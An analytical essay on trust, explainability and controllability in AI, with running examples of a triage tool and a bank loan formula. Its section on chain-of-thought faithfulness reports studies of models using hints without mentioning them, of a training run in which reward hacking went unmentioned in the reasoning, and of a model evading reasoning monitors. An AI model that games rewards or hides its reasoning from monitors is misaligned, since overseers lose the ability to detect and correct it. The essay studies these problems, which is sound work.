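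Benchmark tasks are also more forgiving than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* notes that METR itself lists differences between its tasks and real ones, including that very few of its tasks penalize mistakes. Companies' internal figures are lower. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's data for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were more than thirty times as long. The comparison is rough because employees probably choose tasks for agents differently from how benchmark designers choose theirs, but selection alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

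### How errors change trust

Most users never see such tests. They may know the accuracy figure in the vendor's brochure, and they see how the tool performs in front of them. The conclusion they draw from this is called perceived reliability. In some models of trust, other features, such as explanations, affect trust by changing perceived reliability.

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports large randomised experiments that varied both the accuracy laypeople were told a model had and the accuracy they observed. The experiments measured trust by asking participants how much they trusted the model and by recording how often they revised their own predictions to match its predictions, though the second is strictly a measure of reliance. Stated and observed accuracy both made a difference, and the effect of the stated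 figure could change depending on what participants then saw. A hospital that advertises an accuracy of 95% may therefore find that the figure loses influence once nurses have worked with the tool.

Watching a system work can also mislead people about its reliability. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) showed participants a simulated system that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Some participants corrected the boxes by hand, while others only marked the results as right or wrong. Those who made corrections thought the system less accurate and trusted it less, whether or not they believed it was learning from them. All groups thought it was getting worse, although its accuracy never changed.

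Honeycutt and colleagues then repeated the design with a system that identified the topic of a text, where participants adjusted the list of words most relevant to the topic. Making corrections no longer lowered trust, and participants thought the system was improving although its performance stayed the same. People therefore misjudged constant performance in both tasks. The results probably differed because a misplaced box is plainly an error, whereas changing a list of words feels more like adapting the system to one's own taste.

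Healthcare workers seem to judge each AI recommendation partly on its merits. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study, participants, most of them nurses, rated AI advice on 21 invented cases. They gave incorrect advice substantially lower trust ratings even before they learned it was wrong. Trust declined over one series of cases but stayed fairly stable over the other, so errors do not reduce trust at a steady rate. The pilot study also cites Yang and colleagues, who found that users adjust their trust from one interaction to the next and react especially strongly to failures.

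The timing of an error also affects trust. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, also from 2026, tested software that checks whether a pharmacist has filled a prescription with the right pills. When the software wrongly rejected a correct fill, trust fell most among pharmacists who had already accepted the pills themselves, and less among those who saw the software's verdict from the start. Pharmacists who have just reached the right answer know that the alarm is false, while those who see the alarm first may look for a mismatch that isn't there. Trust therefore depends more on the errors people can recognise than on all the errors a system makes.

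Researchers know less about how trust recovers after an error. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, finds that trust can recover, but that studies conflict on whether early or late errors do more harm. The answer seems to depend on the stakes, the severity of the error and what users expected. The review also warns of "AI error blindness", in which people stop noticing errors they meet repeatedly. To an observer, this could look like recovery, because users' trust returns to its old level even though the tool has not improved.

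*Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* uses a distinction from research on trust between people, which separates failures of competence from failures of integrity. An algorithm's mistakes are usually failures of competence, which suggests that explaining what caused a mistake and where the system's limits lie would repair trust better than a generic apology.

Fully restoring trust after an error is not always the right goal. If a triage tool has a known error rate of 1% and makes one ordinary error in a hundred patients, the nurse using it has learned almost nothing new, and her trust should barely change. If the error reveals that the tool misreads every patient on a certain heart medicine, her trust should fall for those patients and stay low until someone fixes the problem.

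### Why users misjudge reliability

According to some philosophers, a long enough record of success may justify trust even without an explanation, but users seldom have a record that long. If the triage tool gets one patient in a hundred badly wrong, the chance that a nurse sees no such error among her first hundred patients is 0.99^100, or about 37%, as in the hundred-step task. With a tool that is ten times better, the chance is about 90%. A clean record over a hundred patients therefore favours the better tool by only about five to two, even assuming that she would learn of every error.

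After a rare failure, people can overreact and trust a system too little. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people avoid an algorithm because they have seen it err, even though it would still serve them better than the alternative.

Fluent errors are harder to notice than clumsy ones. A language model can word a wrong answer as confidently as a right one, so readers can't tell from the style that it is wrong. The nurses in the pilot study caught some bad advice because it looked implausible for the patient described. This check misses convincing mistakes, which may well make up a larger share of a better model's errors.

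AI agents' abilities also vary between tasks in ways that people do not expect. A human colleague's success at one task is a fair guide to their success at a similar one. At OpenAI, however, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model but only 35% of those that involved launching it.

People who have used a system for a while come to expect errors in certain cases, and they check its output accordingly. If their expectations are wrong, they check the wrong cases, which is one reason a more accurate system does not always lead to better decisions. An update can make the triage tool more accurate and still lead a nurse to make worse decisions for a time, because the tool now fails on patients for whom she had learned to trust it.

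Telling people to be careful does not seem to help much. *Interacting with fallible AI* reports four experiments in which some participants were told to stay sceptical and check every piece of advice, while others received only information. The instruction improved the joint performance of human and AI in one experiment and made no difference in another, while performance tended to get slightly worse in the other two. Participants received the instruction only once, at the start, so repeated reminders might do more. But a nurse cannot tell from a general warning which patients the tool is likely to get wrong, and on a busy night she does not have time to check them all.

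## Explainability

Explainability is the extent to which someone can give the reasons for a system's output in a form that a particular person can understand. It depends on the person as well as the system. When a bank's model rejects a loan application, the engineer who maintains the model and the applicant need different explanations of the decision, and the bank may be able to provide only one.

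Transparency is broader than explainability. A system is transparent when information about it is available, such as its purpose, data, limits and workings. A bank that publishes the full code of its model is transparent, but most customers will learn nothing from the code about their own loans. A bank can also keep its code secret and still tell a customer truthfully why it refused her a loan.

Interpretability is harder to define because writers use the word in several ways. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, note that people often conflate it with explainability. One useful distinction is that a person can follow the workings of an interpretable model directly, whereas other models need a separate explanation. Anyone who can do the arithmetic can follow a short formula. A neural network with billions of parameters is too complex to follow this way,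 so developers add tools that give a simplified explanation of an output afterwards. These "post-hoc" explanations can misrepresent how the model works.

### Two explanations of one refusal

Suppose a bank scores each loan applicant with a formula:

score = 0.5 × income − 0.8 × late payments

Income is in tens of thousands of dollars, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 1. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has made two late payments scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4, so the bank refuses her.

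A *feature attribution* divides the score among the inputs. The simplest version compares her with someone who has no income and no late payments, and assigns +2.0 to her income and −1.6 to her late payments. This suggests that her income helped her, but few such people apply for loans. Suppose the average applicant earns $50,000 and has one late payment, for a score of 1.7. Her score is 1.3 lower, so attributions measured against the average applicant must add up to −1.3 instead of +0.4.

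| Compared with | Effect of income | Effect of late payments |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant with neither | +2.0 | −1.6 |
| The average applicant | −0.5 | −0.8 |

Both rows are correct. Her income counts in her favor in one and against her in the other, so an attribution means little unless the bank also states what it compared her with. SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution tools, uses an average for this comparison.

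A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change that would have altered the decision. With one fewer late payment, she would have scored 1.2, and the bank would have approved the loan. An income of $52,000 would also have been enough. The bank has to choose which of these to mention, and the choice matters to her because she can't undo a late payment but might find a better-paid job. A counterfactual describes the model as it is today, so if the bank raises its threshold next year, she could do everything the letter suggested and still not get the loan.

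The attributions in the table leave out the threshold, so the applicant can't work out from them how close she came to getting the loan. The counterfactual leaves out the weights. If she learns only that she would have got the loan with one fewer late payment, she may tell her brother, who earns $30,000 and has one late payment, that he would be approved, although his score of 0.7 would lead to a refusal.

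Neither explanation justifies the rule. In this formula, a late payment has the same effect as $16,000 less income, and she might reasonably ask why. Only the bank could answer that. It may have data on past borrowers, or it may simply dislike risk.

### Faithful, understood or liked

Researchers who evaluate explanations measure at least three things: whether the explanation is faithful to the model, whether users understand the model better, and whether users are satisfied.

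An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the model does. One test is to change the factor that the explanation mentions and see whether the output changes. Suppose the bank's letter cites the applicant's short time with her employer. Engineers can enter ten years instead of one, and the score stays at 0.4 because the formula doesn't include employment history. This check is trivial for a formula but much harder for a large network, because nobody has a full account of how the network works to compare the explanation with.

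The usual test of understanding is whether a person can predict the output for a new case. For example, someone who understands a bank's lending model should be able to predict that it would reject an applicant who earns $60,000 and has three late payments. A 2020 paper by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal, cited in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), examines which explanations help users make such predictions. Later researchers have examined the same question for explanations that language models write about themselves. Prediction is a stricter test than asking people whether they understand, because people can be sure they understand when they don't.

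*Satisfaction* is what users report when researchers ask whether an explanation was clear or helpful. It is the cheapest of the three to measure.

The bank could write three letters to the same applicant:

- "You have not been with your employer long enough." This is clear and inoffensive, and she may well accept it, but it is false.
- "Your attributions relative to the mean are −0.5 and −0.8." This is faithful, but most customers could not predict anything from it.
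- "We lend to people who earn at least $20,000, plus $16,000 for each late payment." This is the whole rule, and she can use it to predict the outcome for anyone. She may also be furious, because she can now see what the bank thinks a late payment is worth.

Customer satisfaction is a poor guide to the quality of an explanation, since a bank that chose its explanatory letters this way might well send a false one. Trust is no better a guide, because a good explanation of a bad model should lower trust. Atf and Lewis quote Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who likewise argue that interpretable models may produce distrust, and that these models are valuable because they let users work out whether to trust them.

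### How strongly explainability and trust go together

Many developers have built explanations to raise trust. Atf and Lewis tested the assumption that explanations do this with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. They searched three databases for computer science papers from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both explainability and trust. Of 1,305 records, they kept 90 studies that reported the statistics they needed. Most of the studies concerned AI that classifies or predicts, not AI that generates text.

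The pooled correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (the paper's text also gives 0.194), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is weak by the paper's scale, on which moderate correlations start at 0.3, although the abstract calls it moderate. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.04, so differences in explainability are associated with about 4% of the variation in trust.

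The results also differed from study to study, and about 78% of that variation (the I² statistic) came from real differences between the studies rather than from chance. By a rough calculation from the paper's figure for the variance of the true effects (0.009), the correlation in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere between about zero and 0.4. A hospital therefore can't learn much from the average of 0.2 about what explanations would do for its own triage tool.

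Atf and Lewis conclude that explainability modestly increases trust, but a correlation alone can't establish that. If a survey asks the same people how explainable a system is and how much they trust it, those who like the system will tend to rate both highly. Two of the studies Atf and Lewis discuss point to other complications. Cech and Wagner worked with residents of a Vienna district on a tool that showed people their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but they trusted the tool largely because they believed researchers had made it, rather than a for-profit company. Jackie Ayoub and colleagues found that explanations of a model's verdicts on claims about COVID-19 raised trust, more so for false claims than for true ones.

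The pooled figure also doesn't measure whether the extra trust was deserved. A correlation of 0.2 could come from people who learned to trust good systems or from people persuaded by fluent explanations. To tell these apart, researchers have to look at what people do when the AI is wrong.

### What people do when the AI is wrong

Language models can produce a readable justification for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested justifications of varying persuasiveness. The justifications made people rely more on the AI's predictions, but reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and average accuracy did not clearly improve. People also took longer to respond, and their response times varied more, which would matter in an emergency department.

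Explanations do not always have even this effect. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), roughly 200 participants received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or none. Their confidence in their decisions averaged 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale, and their self-rated reliance hardly differed either. They were a little more confident when the AI was more certain, so they seem to have paid attention to its certainty whether or not anyone explained it.

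*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng et al., 2026) tries to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer it accompanies. In the first experiment, 27 students worked on visual puzzles in which a grid of shapes has one panel missing. They chose an answer, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw either an explanation in words or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. They could change their answer after each of these two steps. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after students saw the AI's answer, while their confidence hardly changed. The explanation then raised their confidence slightly, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, without improving accuracy, which was 48.8%.

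The second experiment used harder puzzles and five groups of 20 students. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. One group saw the AI's answer with an explanation written by a language model, and another saw the answer with the probability the AI gave to each of the eight options. "Error recovery" meant rejecting the AI's wrong answer and finding the right one. A third experiment gave 80 students logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, again with an AI that was right six times out of ten. The results for explanations and probabilities were as follows.

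| Task and support | Followed the AI when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions, explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, students who saw an explanation recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for students who saw probabilities. The first version of the paper treated this as strong evidence that fluent explanations hide errors, and named the pattern the "Persuasion Paradox". The revised version is more cautious. It reports that the difference was not statistically significant (p = .055), and its new title no longer mentions the paradox.

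The revision rightly makes a weaker claim, though the original result may still be true. With 20 students in a group and four wrong answers each, the two percentages stand for 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80. A p-value of .055 means that a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in 18 if the two kinds of support worked equally well. This is suggestive evidence from a small study, and it doesn't prove either that there is a difference or that there is none. The first version also reported the same test statistic for error recovery as for accuracy in both the puzzle and the logic experiment, which looks like a mistake.

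The comparison also can't show that explanations made students worse at catching errors than the AI's answer alone would have, because it only sets explanations against probabilities. The first experiment did compare explanations with the answer alone. When the AI was wrong, students were right 33.67% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. Probabilities may simply have been more useful on these puzzles. A student who doubts the AI's first choice can look at its second, while a student who has only an explanation of a wrong answer has to start again, and students without any AI solved only about a quarter of the puzzles.

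On the logic questions, the order was reversed. Students with explanations recovered from 47.5% of errors, compared with 35.0% for those who saw probabilities and 27.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. They were the only group to score higher than the AI, which scored 60%. Students who had explanations by human experts instead scored 55.5%.

Cohen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the reversal. Readers can easily compare a verbal argument with a verbal question, but they have to turn a verbal account of a puzzle back into shapes. The probabilities were also worse on the logic questions, where the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. But the experiments differed in the task, the model and the quality of the explanations, so they can't show which of these caused the reversal. The participants were students of science and engineering, and nurses or loan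 officers might respond differently.

I think explanations help when people can check them. For example, a student with a passage in front of her can look for the flaw in an argument about it. This would also explain why persuasiveness alone doesn't improve decisions, since a more persuasive argument isn't necessarily easier to check. It remains a guess until someone runs an experiment that varies only how easy the explanations are to check.

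The first version also concluded that ratings of trust and clarity are poor predictors of performance, but its results only partly support this. In both group experiments, students were most accurate with the support they rated highest for trust, which was probabilities for the puzzles and AI explanations for the logic questions. The first experiment supports the conclusion better, since confidence rose but accuracy did not.

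### Whether written reasoning is an explanation

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. It looks like the ideal explanation because it comes from the model itself, in plain language, before the answer. If a hospital replaced its triage formula with such a model, the nurse could read that the model had considered the patient's age, then his pulse, and decided on an urgent rating.

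The reasoning is faithful if it shows why the model gave that rating, and researchers can test this with hints. In the triage case, they might add a line to the notes saying that a colleague suspects indigestion. If the rating drops and the reasoning never mentions the colleague, the reasoning has left out something that changed the answer. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot tested 11 models from six families with hints. The models often used simple hints without mentioning them, but this fell almost to the baseline when a hint required some computation to use.

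This would be expected if models do part of their computation in the written text when a problem is hard. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but it may need to write out the steps of a long calculation. The nurse's case is unfortunately closer to the simple hint. A model may need only one step to go from "72, chest pain" to "urgent", and the paragraph it writes around that answer could have no effect on it.

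*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, argues that complete faithfulness is too much to ask of a model's chain of thought. The paper accepts that this written reasoning is not the model's full computation, but holds that it is still valuable if a reader can use it to identify specific aspects of the model's behaviour, such as whether it is about to cause harm. A developer who scans thousands of transcripts for signs of cheating can benefit from reasoning that is usually revealing, even if it sometimes isn't. A person who receives a single decision cannot rely on this in the same way, because the reasoning behind that decision may be one of the exceptions.

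Training can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which presents Google's safety work on one of its newest models, describes a training run that went wrong. The run penalised a model for *reward hacking*, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. By accident, the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's full report. Over the course of training, words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

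Someone who read all the model's reasoning could have caught at most 89% of the shortcuts at the start of training and at most 64% at the end. Anyone who relied on the reasoning alone would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and did not produce a released model, so the percentages don't describe the products people use.

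*Gemini 4 Argon*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a passage from the report in which Google's stated policy is to avoid training models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning. In Mowshowitz's own summary, the new model can often evade such monitoring when it has a motive to, but does worse on hard tasks when it tries. This fits Dhoot's result. Reasoning is difficult to fake on hard tasks because the model needs it.

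The same pressure could easily arise in products whose makers don't want to hide anything. If a company trains a model on users' ratings of its explanations, it rewards explanations that people like. Some of these will be faithful, but the ratings don't ensure it.

A model's written reasoning can explain its answer, but a reader can't assume that it does. It is often a useful record of how the model reached its answer on long problems, but on short ones it may be misleading, even though nobody intended it to be.

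### Reading the network itself

One way around the problem would be to ignore what the model writes and study the network directly. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts the history of this approach, called mechanistic interpretability. Researchers can see every simulated neuron and connection, and at first they hoped to find single neurons for single concepts, such as cats, but this failed. In 2023 they had more success with combinations of neurons, but by 2024 and 2025 the results had become confusing. Different teams produced different maps of the same model, and a combination that seemed to stand for "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. For practical tasks, such as detecting when a model is lying, the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods, and researchers gave up hope that any single technique would be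 enough.

The outlook has recently improved. Nick Cammarata, of the company Goodfire, announced in 2026 that researchers can now understand most neurons in large language models. In a preliminary audit of one model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the units had one main function. *I Can See Everything*, a review of the reactions, calls this an important contribution but says some of the excitement is overdone, partly because the 90% is not directly comparable with the much lower figure from earlier work.

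Even knowing what every neuron does would not make the network explainable to everyone. An engineer with that knowledge would still have to pick out the few facts that matter to a customer, as the bank had to choose between two counterfactuals. The engineer's summary would also be an explanation, so someone would have to test whether it was faithful to the network.

### Whether a reliable system needs explaining

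Explanations often mislead, which raises the question of whether trust requires them. *The Beauty of Something Grown* points out that people knew steam engines worked long before they understood the underlying mechanics. Engineers had good reason to rely on an engine that had run for years, even before thermodynamics was developed.

This thought reflects a general theory in philosophy called *reliabilism*, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. People are justified in believing their eyes without knowing any optics. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the theory to computers under the name *computational reliabilism*. On their account, people can be justified in believing the output of a system too complex for anyone to follow if they have good grounds to think it reliable.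 Those grounds include formal checks, comparison with real data, tests of whether results hold up when conditions change, a history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts in the field.

The theory seriously challenges the view that warranted trust requires explanations. The nurse in the emergency department wants to know whether her patient is in danger. If the triage tool has a long and well-documented record with patients like him, she is entitled to believe its rating, and an explanation about his pulse may add little. The explanation also needs support, whether it comes from the same network or another program. Unless she can check it herself, she has to rely on the record of whatever produced it, so she depends on the reliability of the explanation as well as the rating.

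Much of the evidence on explanations fits this argument. If a persuasive justification makes people more likely to follow wrong advice, they would be better off with an accurate error rate. On the puzzles of Cohen and colleagues, probabilities, which indicate how reliable a single answer is, worked at least as well as explanations. But on the logic questions the probabilities were misleading and the explanations helped, so information about reliability can also mislead people.

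A model's record of success also covers only the conditions under which the data were collected. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described models trained on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The models had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Asthma patients did die less often in those records, because hospitals gave them intensive care straight away. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have discharged some of its most vulnerable patients. Tests on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the error, because those records contained the same pattern. Doctors could recognise it because the researchers used models whose rules people could read.

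A defender of computational reliabilism can answer that the asthma model was not reliable for its purpose, and that this is why the theory counts expert judgement among the grounds for reliability. That seems right, but if experts need to see a model's reasons to judge whether it is reliable, then explanations help establish reliability. Someone needed an explanation before the hospital installed the tool, though the nurse may not need one for each patient.

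Explanations also help people contest a decision, which has little to do with whether a belief is justified. Suppose that one of the loan applicant's two late payments belongs to another customer with the same name. The formula worked as the bank intended, but with the wrong data. If the bank names late payments as a reason, she can ask for the record, find the mistake and get the loan with a corrected score of 1.2. If the bank tells her only that its model is right about 95% of borrowers, she has nothing to check. She might also accept the data and dispute the rule, arguing that no late payment should count for as much as $16,000 of income. Atf and Lewis use "explicability" for the wider aim that people affected by a decision can understand it and, if necessary, challenge it. For similar reasons, some laws give people a right to an explanation.

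Computational reliabilism can therefore justify a nurse in believing a rating that she can't explain, but it is a poor reason for a bank to stop explaining its refusals. An explanation used to contest a decision must above all be faithful to how the decision was made, even if the applicant dislikes it or it doesn't raise her trust in the bank. If the bank chose its letters by how many complaints they prevented, the letters would probably discourage customers from checking their records, including customers whose records wrongly list somebody else's late payment.

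## Controllability

Controllability is how far a person or another outside agent can direct, correct, override or stop a system in time to affect the outcome. A nurse has control over a triage tool's rating if she can change it while the patient is still at her desk. If the tool sends patients to the waiting room by itself and she reads the ratings an hour later, she can still change them, but too late to help a patient who was having a heart attack.

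### Four kinds of control

Controllability covers four things that people often confuse. A user may be able to adjust a single output, as when a nurse using an AI triage tool moves a patient from "can wait" to "urgent". An operator may be able to override or stop the whole system, for example by switching the tool off and sorting patients by hand. An organisation may be able to withdraw the system, as a hospital does if it ends its contract for the tool. The fourth, meaningful human control, is more demanding because it requires the system to respond to human reasons and someone who understands the system to be responsible for what it does.

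Suppose an update makes the tool misread every blood pressure. If the nurse can adjust ratings but can't stop the tool, she has to correct each patient's rating for the rest of the night. The hospital may be able to withdraw the tool with a month's notice, but that won't help tonight's patients. The hospital may also have an off switch that nobody uses, because nobody there knows the tool well enough to notice the error.

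ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) is mainly about the operator's kind of control. It distinguishes this from "user controllability", a term in another ISO/IEC standard that concerns the interface, and from "control" in risk management, which means an organisation's ability to restrict risky activities. The controller can be a human "or another external agent", such as a second program that shuts down the triage tool, so a system can be controllable in this sense even if no person can control it.

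### Meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term to a 2013 report by the non-governmental organisation Article 36 on autonomy in British weapons. By 2014 the term was central to United Nations discussions of autonomous weapons. Governments broadly agree on the ideal but not on a definition, and the United States has criticised the term as subjective and ambiguous.

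In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for it:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances.
- *Tracing*: at least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of it, and its behaviour can be traced back to that understanding.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, use a thermometer to explain tracking. The mercury moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity changes, so it tracks temperature. The insurer's symptom app keeps borderline cases at home to save money, so by the same test it tracks the insurer's costs. Members can ignore or delete the app, but it does not respond to the reason that matters most, whether they are in danger.

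In one of the paper's examples, an employer uses AI to score recorded job interviews by facial expression, word choice and tone of voice. The AI learned from interviews with current employees and their performance reviews. The employer chooses the pass mark and hopes to make its staff more diverse, but receives no explanation of the scores. The employer has a good deal of control in the ordinary sense. Yet if the AI favours people who talk like the current staff, it is not tracking the employer's wish for diversity, and nobody at the company understands the AI well enough to find out.

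Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn the two conditions into four properties that designers can work towards. The system should have explicit moral limits on where it operates, and the people and the AI in it should have compatible pictures of the situation. A person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. The AI's actions should also be explicitly linked to people who know they are responsible for them.

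The requirement to match responsibility to ability is the easiest to apply. The paper describes a car that can complete whole trips by itself, as its maker advertises. The driver must still stay alert throughout and take over on request, but the car does not check whether the driver is alert. If the driver reacts too late after an hour with nothing to do, it seems unfair to put all the blame on the driver, because the design made this failure likely.

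Critics object that meaningful human control is ill-defined and gives designers little concrete guidance. The four properties help, but they don't specify whose reasons a system should track. With a triage tool, for example, the nurse wants the sickest patients seen first, the manager wants short queues, and a patient in pain wants to be seen now. The tool can't track all of these at once, so two people who applied the tracking condition to it could reach different verdicts.

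### Observing a system and taking it over

ISO/IEC also sets two practical conditions for controllability. The system must show the controller its state, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions to change that state. A *state* is a stage of operation, such as "rating patients" or "paused". A controller can learn the state by requesting values from the system, receiving its signals or watching what it does.

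A system's safety is separate from whether it works as specified. The specification gives the example of a credit system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the customer won't repay. The system has failed to work as specified but has not entered an unsafe state. Conversely, a triage tool designed only for adults could run exactly as specified while underestimating how sick toddlers are, and a nurse who watched only for error messages would not notice the problem.

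With deep learning, designers cannot work out every possible output in advance, so a system may have states that nobody has identified. The specification counts uncertain states as unsafe. This rule is sensible, but an operator can apply it only if she has some way of knowing that the state is uncertain.

A controller acts through *control points*, such as a switch or a software function. In a *transfer of control*, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over. The new controller still has to decide what to do and do it, since the transfer alone does not correct anything.

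Transferring control also takes time, energy and materials, and it can have side effects. If the triage tool fails with 12 people waiting, and the nurse needs two minutes to reassess each of them, taking over takes her 24 minutes, and the most urgent patient may be the last one she reaches. According to the specification, a transfer should ideally stay within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity and interrupt both sides as little as possible. What is reasonable depends on the use, and 24 minutes might be acceptable on a quiet night but not after a train crash.

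During a transfer, the nurse may not know which ratings the tool produced before the fault, and the tool may not be able to detect whether anyone has taken over. Without a clear signal, patients might be ranked twice or not at all. Taking over can therefore include a confirmation that the transfer has happened.

The worst case is an *out of control state*, the specification's term for an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or carry out workable instructions. A broken connection, a defect, a lack of resources or a security problem can cause it. Even a stop instruction that works may not undo what has already happened. For example, switching off the triage tool doesn't bring back a patient who went home because of its rating.

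### Cars with and without drivers

For years, car makers have rated possible malfunctions for controllability under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. They also rate each malfunction for severity and exposure (how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction is dangerous), and the three ratings together determine how strict the safety requirements are. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* stresses that controllability here means control by the driver, not by the car's electronics.

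The classes run from C0, for malfunctions that are controllable in general, to C3, for those that are difficult or impossible to control. A radio that suddenly gets louder would be near the bottom of the scale, and a complete loss of brakes on a motorway would be at the top.

The scale depends on an attentive driver. EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work?* explains that controllability is always C3 if nobody is driving. This rating is correct, but engineers can't use it to compare how well driverless designs handle failures. A driverless truck that pulls over safely when a sensor fails gets the same class as one that keeps driving regardless.

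*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary et al., 2026) proposes supplementing the standard with two measures to fill the gap. *Transferability* is a vehicle's ability to hand over to a backup system and reach a safe condition before a fault can cause harm. *Predictability* is how well pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can anticipate the vehicle's actions in time to respond. Three of the paper's six authors work for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck.

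| Class | ISO 26262: can the driver avoid harm? | Proposed: can the vehicle's backup avoid harm? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Controllable in general | Backup takes over without interruption |
| 1 | Harder than C0 | Backup usually reaches a safe condition in time, with minor limitations |
| 2 | Harder than C1 | Backup works only under some conditions |
| 3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Backup often fails or comes too late |

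The proposal also compares what a backup is designed to do with what it can do on a particular road. A truck built to pull onto the hard shoulder might belong in class 1. But if parked cars block the shoulder, it may only be able to stop in its lane, which could put it in class 2, a gap of one class. The manufacturer would then have to qualify its claim, test further or restrict where the truck drives.

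These measures seem much more useful than a scale on which every driverless vehicle scores C3, but C0 to C3 were meant to measure something else. A vehicle with an excellent backup is more reliable because it copes with its own faults, but it gives the passenger no more power to stop it. When there is no longer a driver, "controllability" can therefore come to mean a kind of reliability.

### What control does to trust and use

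The best-known experiments on control concern algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid a useful algorithm after seeing it err. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that most people were willing to use a forecasting algorithm if they knew nothing about its performance. People who had seen it err were much more likely to prefer a human's forecasts, even if they had also seen it beat the human.

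In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether a little control would reduce people's reluctance to use algorithms. In their first experiment, 288 people estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real school students on a maths test and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They were told that they had access to a statistical model whose estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

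When people had to take the model's forecasts unchanged or not use them at all, only 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. When they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts with their own, 73% chose it.

The second experiment, with 816 online participants, varied how much they could adjust the model's output. When they could not adjust it, 47% chose the model. When they could adjust it by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it, respectively.

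An adjustment of two percentiles is tiny compared with an average error of 17.5. Under the payment rule, it could change a person's bonus by at most ten cents. Most people adjusted the forecasts by less than they were allowed to, and those with a limit of two changed them by 1.33 on average. So they seem to have wanted some control over the result, but cared little about how much. Being able to adjust the forecasts also made people more accurate, because more of them used the model.

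These experiments measured use, which is not the same as trust. In the first two, Dietvorst and colleagues found that many more people chose the model when they could adjust it, but confidence in the model did not differ notably between the groups. In a third experiment, with 818 people, those who had adjusted the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model was better than they were. The model was simple and the stakes were small, so it is hard to say how far the result applies to a hospital.

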